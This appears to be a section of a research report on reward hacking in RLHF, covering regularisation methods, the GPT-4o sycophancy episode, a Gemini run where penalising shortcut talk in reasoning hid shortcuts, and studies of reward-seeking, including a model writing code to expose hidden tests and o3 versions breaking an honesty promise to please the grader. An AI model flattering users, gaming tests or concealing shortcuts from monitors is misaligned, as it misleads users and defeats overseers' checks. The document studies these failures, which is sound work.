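Recent evidence suggests that pessimistic scoring improves little on averaging when selection is mild. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Ranking answers by the lowest score any model gave them, or penalising disagreement between models, raised this to 10.8%, a difference of one problem. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7%.

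Ensembles did help in this test, however. Choosing answers with all five reward models gave correct answers to 2.8 percentage points more of the problems than choosing with one model did on average, and the winning scores overstated quality by less. The language model that wrote the answers got only about 3% of them right, which limits what the test can show about stronger systems. Eisenstein and colleagues also found only small differences between ways of combining scores. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, where pessimism mattered more, the search covered up to 12,500 responses and a quarter of the labels were wrong.

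To learn a good policy with pessimism, the developer also needs enough comparisons involving good responses to keep their uncertainty penalties small. Bad responses need less data, because uncertainty lowers their scores anyway. But the developer must be able to detect when reward estimates are uncertain. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

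Chi-squared regularisation avoids the need to estimate uncertainty for each response. It penalises the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average over the reference policy's responses of

(policy's probability / reference policy's probability − 1)²

A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) shows why this helps:

average reward error under the policy ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √(average squared error under the reference policy)

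Keeping χ² small therefore limits how much the proxy can overstate the policy's true reward, as long as the reward model is accurate on average for the reference policy's responses.

KL divergence protects much less than χ² divergence against errors on rare responses. Suppose one policy raises a type of response from 50% of its output to 90%, and another raises a rare type from 0.1% to 10%. Both have a KL divergence of about 0.37 nats, but χ² is 0.64 for the first policy and 9.8 for the second, because the second relies much more on responses with few data.

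*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* cites chi-squared preference optimisation, which adds a χ² penalty to DPO. If one response's probability does not change, KL regularisation makes a response whose reward is 5τ higher 148 times as likely as before, where τ is the weight on the penalty. Adding half of the χ² divergence to the KL divergence in the penalty makes it only 4.5 times as likely.

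The corresponding guarantee requires that some good policy has a low χ² divergence from the reference policy. If the best responses are very rare under the reference policy, the penalty also discourages the policy from producing them. A developer who wants the policy to produce such responses needs data about them.

### Staying close to the reference policy

A KL penalty works like the scaling factor that shrinks a plug-in portfolio towards cash. After merging its policies, *WARP* moves the parameters only a fraction η of the way from the starting policy to the merged one, which is an even closer parallel to a cautious investor holding a fraction of the plug-in portfolio. For small changes, this is roughly equivalent to multiplying the KL penalty's strength by 1/η. *WARP* usually sets η to 0.3, which is like making the penalty a little over three times as strong.

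Shrinkage alone can lower performance. With 25% of labels wrong, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty strength of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation of a single reward model, and this noticeably reduced the final gold score. With either pessimistic ensemble, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and hardly reduced the score. Without any penalty, the pessimistic ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

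A more accurate reward should need less shrinkage. In the Gaussian example, the ideal scaling factor is 0.32 for one reward model and 0.71 for an average of five with independent errors. The experiments in *WARM* agree with the direction of this prediction, since the best KL penalty was weaker for the merged reward model than for a single one.

A fixed reference policy can also hold back useful changes. In *WARP*, a penalty of 0.1 for moving away from the starting policy made the reward level off at about −0.62, compared with about −0.46 for a penalty of 0.01. Ramé and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's own parameters, which allowed the reward to keep rising. This is like shrinking a portfolio towards a recent average of the investor's own holdings instead of towards cash, which keeps each change small but still lets the changes add up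 to a large one.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses a reference policy between the starting policy and the current one. It reports higher rewards at a given level of KL regularisation on all three datasets tested. Part of this advantage may come from how KL is measured. The KL figure for the new method combines distances from both policies, so the same figure could correspond to a larger distance from the starting policy.

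Early stopping also limits how far the policy moves, but it depends on choosing the right moment. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) found that the KL divergence in standard training could overshoot and then fall back. A rule that stops training at a fixed KL limit may therefore stop too soon, while a developer who watches only the proxy reward may stop too late.

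### New labels and reweighted reward models

Developers can collect new data about the responses that training now favours, but an investor usually cannot do the equivalent, because the past ten years of returns happened only once. Developers also need new data more than investors do, because training can lead the policy to produce responses unlike any that people have compared.

When new labels are too expensive, developers can give more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current output. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, weight each comparison by the probability of its two responses under the current policy, divided by their probability under the original policy. If one response is now three times as likely and the other twice as likely, the comparison counts six times as much.

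Reweighting can help even with unlimited data if the reward model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent people's preferences exactly. Such a model has to give up some accuracy on some responses to be more accurate on others. Standard training makes it most accurate on the original policy's responses, and reweighting shifts its accuracy towards the current policy's responses. If the model could represent people's preferences exactly, reweighting would not have this benefit and would usually make the estimates noisier.

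Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a gold reward model for evaluation. They alternated between training the policy and retraining the reward model on the same reweighted comparisons, each time moving the KL reference to the latest policy. The table shows how often the trained policy's summaries scored higher under the gold model than the dataset's reference summaries.

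| Language model | Standard training | Reweighted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |

The gains were smaller on a chatbot task, about three percentage points for each of the two models tested. In another summary test, GPT-4.1 Nano provided both the training labels and the final judgements, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

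In a separate comparison with one run per method, standard training reached 59.6%, moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from moving the reference and did not require a new reward model. Weakening the KL penalty in standard training also helped, but less than the full method did.

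The reweighting was also very mild in practice. Because extreme weights make the estimates noisy, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power of 0.001 and then smoothed them further. Before that further smoothing, a comparison that had become a million times as likely under the current policy would count only about 1.4% more than one whose likelihood had not changed.

The Gaussian model shows why they needed such caution. If the policy has moved 2 nats, applying the full weights to 100,000 old comparisons would leave about as much information as 34 comparisons drawn from the current policy, because a few of the old comparisons would receive nearly all the weight. Reweighting can therefore correct only small shifts reliably, and a policy that has moved further needs new labels.

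New labels have to come from a reliable source, because synthetic labels can repeat the errors of the system that produced them. Ackermann and colleagues tested a baseline that samples responses from the current policy and retrains the reward model on synthetic labels instead of human ones. On the summary task, it did worse than standard training, with win rates of 57.1% for the smaller Pythia model and 72.8% for Qwen.

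Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that repeated updates may lead a policy and its evaluator to develop the same blind spots. New human labels do not correct mistakes that labellers make consistently. Correcting those requires a different source of evidence, such as fact-checking each answer.

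## Evidence from production training and deployed models

For most user requests, the developers of a deployed model have no gold reward model or answer key. They notice a harmful error in the reward through users' reactions, testers' impressions or some separate measurement, and outsiders learn about it only if the company publishes it. The few published cases therefore cannot show how common such errors are. Companies also rarely describe a second training run that differs in only one respect, so it can be hard to tell estimation error from misspecification.

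### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

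A modest change in the weights could have a large effect. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the combined reward gives users' ratings a weight of w and the primary signal a weight of 1 − w. A flattering answer scores 2 higher than a frank one on users' ratings and 1 lower on the primary signal, so its combined reward is higher by 3w − 1. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and the penalty strength τ is 0.1, raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the share of flattering answers from 27% to 88%. This would happen even if the developers had estimated both signals perfectly.

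The tests before release mostly favoured the update. It did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the measurements over the testers' impressions and released the update.

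The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

GPT-4o's sycophancy was probably due to misspecification. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A rating given just after an answer mostly reflects how the answer feels at that moment, and collecting more such ratings would only measure that feeling more precisely.

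The A/B tests support this diagnosis. Chance errors in a limited set of ratings would probably not have recurred in a new group of users, but the new group also liked the update. The tests looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The tests and the new reward signal therefore had much the same bias, like the two models in Bastani and colleagues' refugee example. Afrin and Shihab recommend using a measure of quality with different errors. The expert testers provided one, but their impressions were vague and OpenAI gave them less weight.

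OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no training runs that left out one change at a time, so the contribution of the ratings signal is unknown. Estimation error could also have been a factor.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a smaller case, with a comparison run, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning during training.

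Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the training run. But the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted the telltale words would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour had got worse.

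This is misspecification, because the penalty applied to talking about shortcuts but not to taking them. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model's use of such words stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the fall. Google described the run as small and said it was not part of any production model.

### Passive selection and active pursuit

An optimiser can exploit an error without any information about its source. Mean-variance optimisation does this, as does reinforcement learning when it reinforces a response that happened to score well. Both passively select errors that happen to be favourable, and only from the errors they encounter, as with the "python" flaw in the checker experiments.

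A capable language model can also learn that some process scores its answers, and adjust them to suit that process. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A grader here is any process that scores or monitors the model, including a reward model. A model can earn high rewards without being a reward-seeker if training has made the rewarded behaviour habitual.

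The distinction matters because a reward-seeker can find errors that training has never rewarded. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included code designed to reveal the task's hidden tests in its intermediate submissions. A model that gets this information can tailor its answer to the tests instead of relying on a lucky guess.

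A reward-seeker that learns the grader now prefers something else can also change its behaviour at once, without any new reward, whereas a model with a habit needs further training to lose it.

A more accurate reward might not remove the problem. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that follows the developers' intentions give the same answers, so training can't favour one over the other. They may behave differently later if the grader is flawed or the reward-seeker detects no grader. The second of the five predictions, that more preference data raises the true gain, therefore covers only part of the risk. Portfolio optimisation has no obvious counterpart to this problem, because portfolio weights contain no information about how the investor estimated the returns.

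Active pursuit can still begin with passive selection. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as selecting patterns of thought by their consequences. If reasoning about the grader tends to produce higher scores, training will make that reasoning more common, just as it would with a phrase that happened to raise scores.

### A test on versions of o3

Ordinary behaviour may not reveal a reward-seeker, so Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader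 supposedly liked, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

Both sets of documents had to include a second party with the opposite preference. In early trials that described only one party's wishes, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please users.

The researchers put the information in training documents because a capable model might recognise that a preference stated in its instructions is a test. OpenAI researchers note that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

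For each pair of copies, Højmark and colleagues calculated

gap = log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂))

Here R₁ is how often the model shows a behaviour when the grader supposedly prefers it, and R₂ is how often it does so when the other party supposedly prefers it. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's supposed preferences more than the other party's. Measuring the gap in log odds allows a fair comparison between rare and common behaviours.

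They first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each version was trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the versions OpenAI released. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, since that would probably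 have affected every pairing.

Another test gave the model a more serious choice. It had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete a task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

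The late version had broken promises at about the same rate before training on the documents, so the 87% does not show that they taught it to do so. The larger change was the drop to 9% when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest in general, so they rely on the difference between copies.

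The late version's behaviour therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, but the reason is unknown. Estimation error in a reward model cannot explain the difference between the two copies, since they came from the same saved version and only the documents changed. Flaws in the original rewards may have encouraged reward-seeking during the run. In a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But the o3 experiment had no second run with better rewards, so it cannot show whether such flaws were necessary.

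The comparison between copies is well controlled, but the comparison between early and late versions comes from one run in which many things changed at once. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They also could not rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one party. On some tasks, the models rarely recalled the information in the documents.

There is some similar evidence from other companies' models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's training reward fell. This suggests that the representation helped the model score well, though a model might also use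 it to work out what a task requires.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

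As a simplified example that is not from the paper, suppose that a trick specific to one environment appears in 1% of responses at the start, while reasoning about the grader appears in 0.001%. Each training step in that environment multiplies the trick's relative frequency by e^0.02. Reasoning about the grader is half as effective, so each step multiplies its relative frequency by only e^0.01, but it gains from steps in every environment.

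With 1,000 steps in a single environment, the trick ends up over 20 million times as common as reasoning about the grader. If the same 1,000 steps are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick gains from only 100 steps. Reasoning about the grader still gains from all 1,000 and ends up about three times as common as the trick in each environment.

The benefit depends on how well learning in one environment transfers to the others. If training a model to reason about the grader in one environment did not make it more likely to do so elsewhere, only 100 steps in each environment would reinforce that reasoning, and the trick would remain about 2,700 times as common as that reasoning.

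*Physics of RL* describes an earlier toy model with a similar result. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for reward-seeking to dominate. It may not develop even in very long runs, so the amount of training alone does not determine the outcome.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Unlike with o3, the later version did not side more with the grader. This was one person's course project, but the code and results are public, so others can check whether the method missed something. If the result holds, this kind of training does not always increase reward-seeking. Neither experiment varied only the mix of training tasks, so comparing o3 with Olmo 3 does not show whether task variety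 made the difference.
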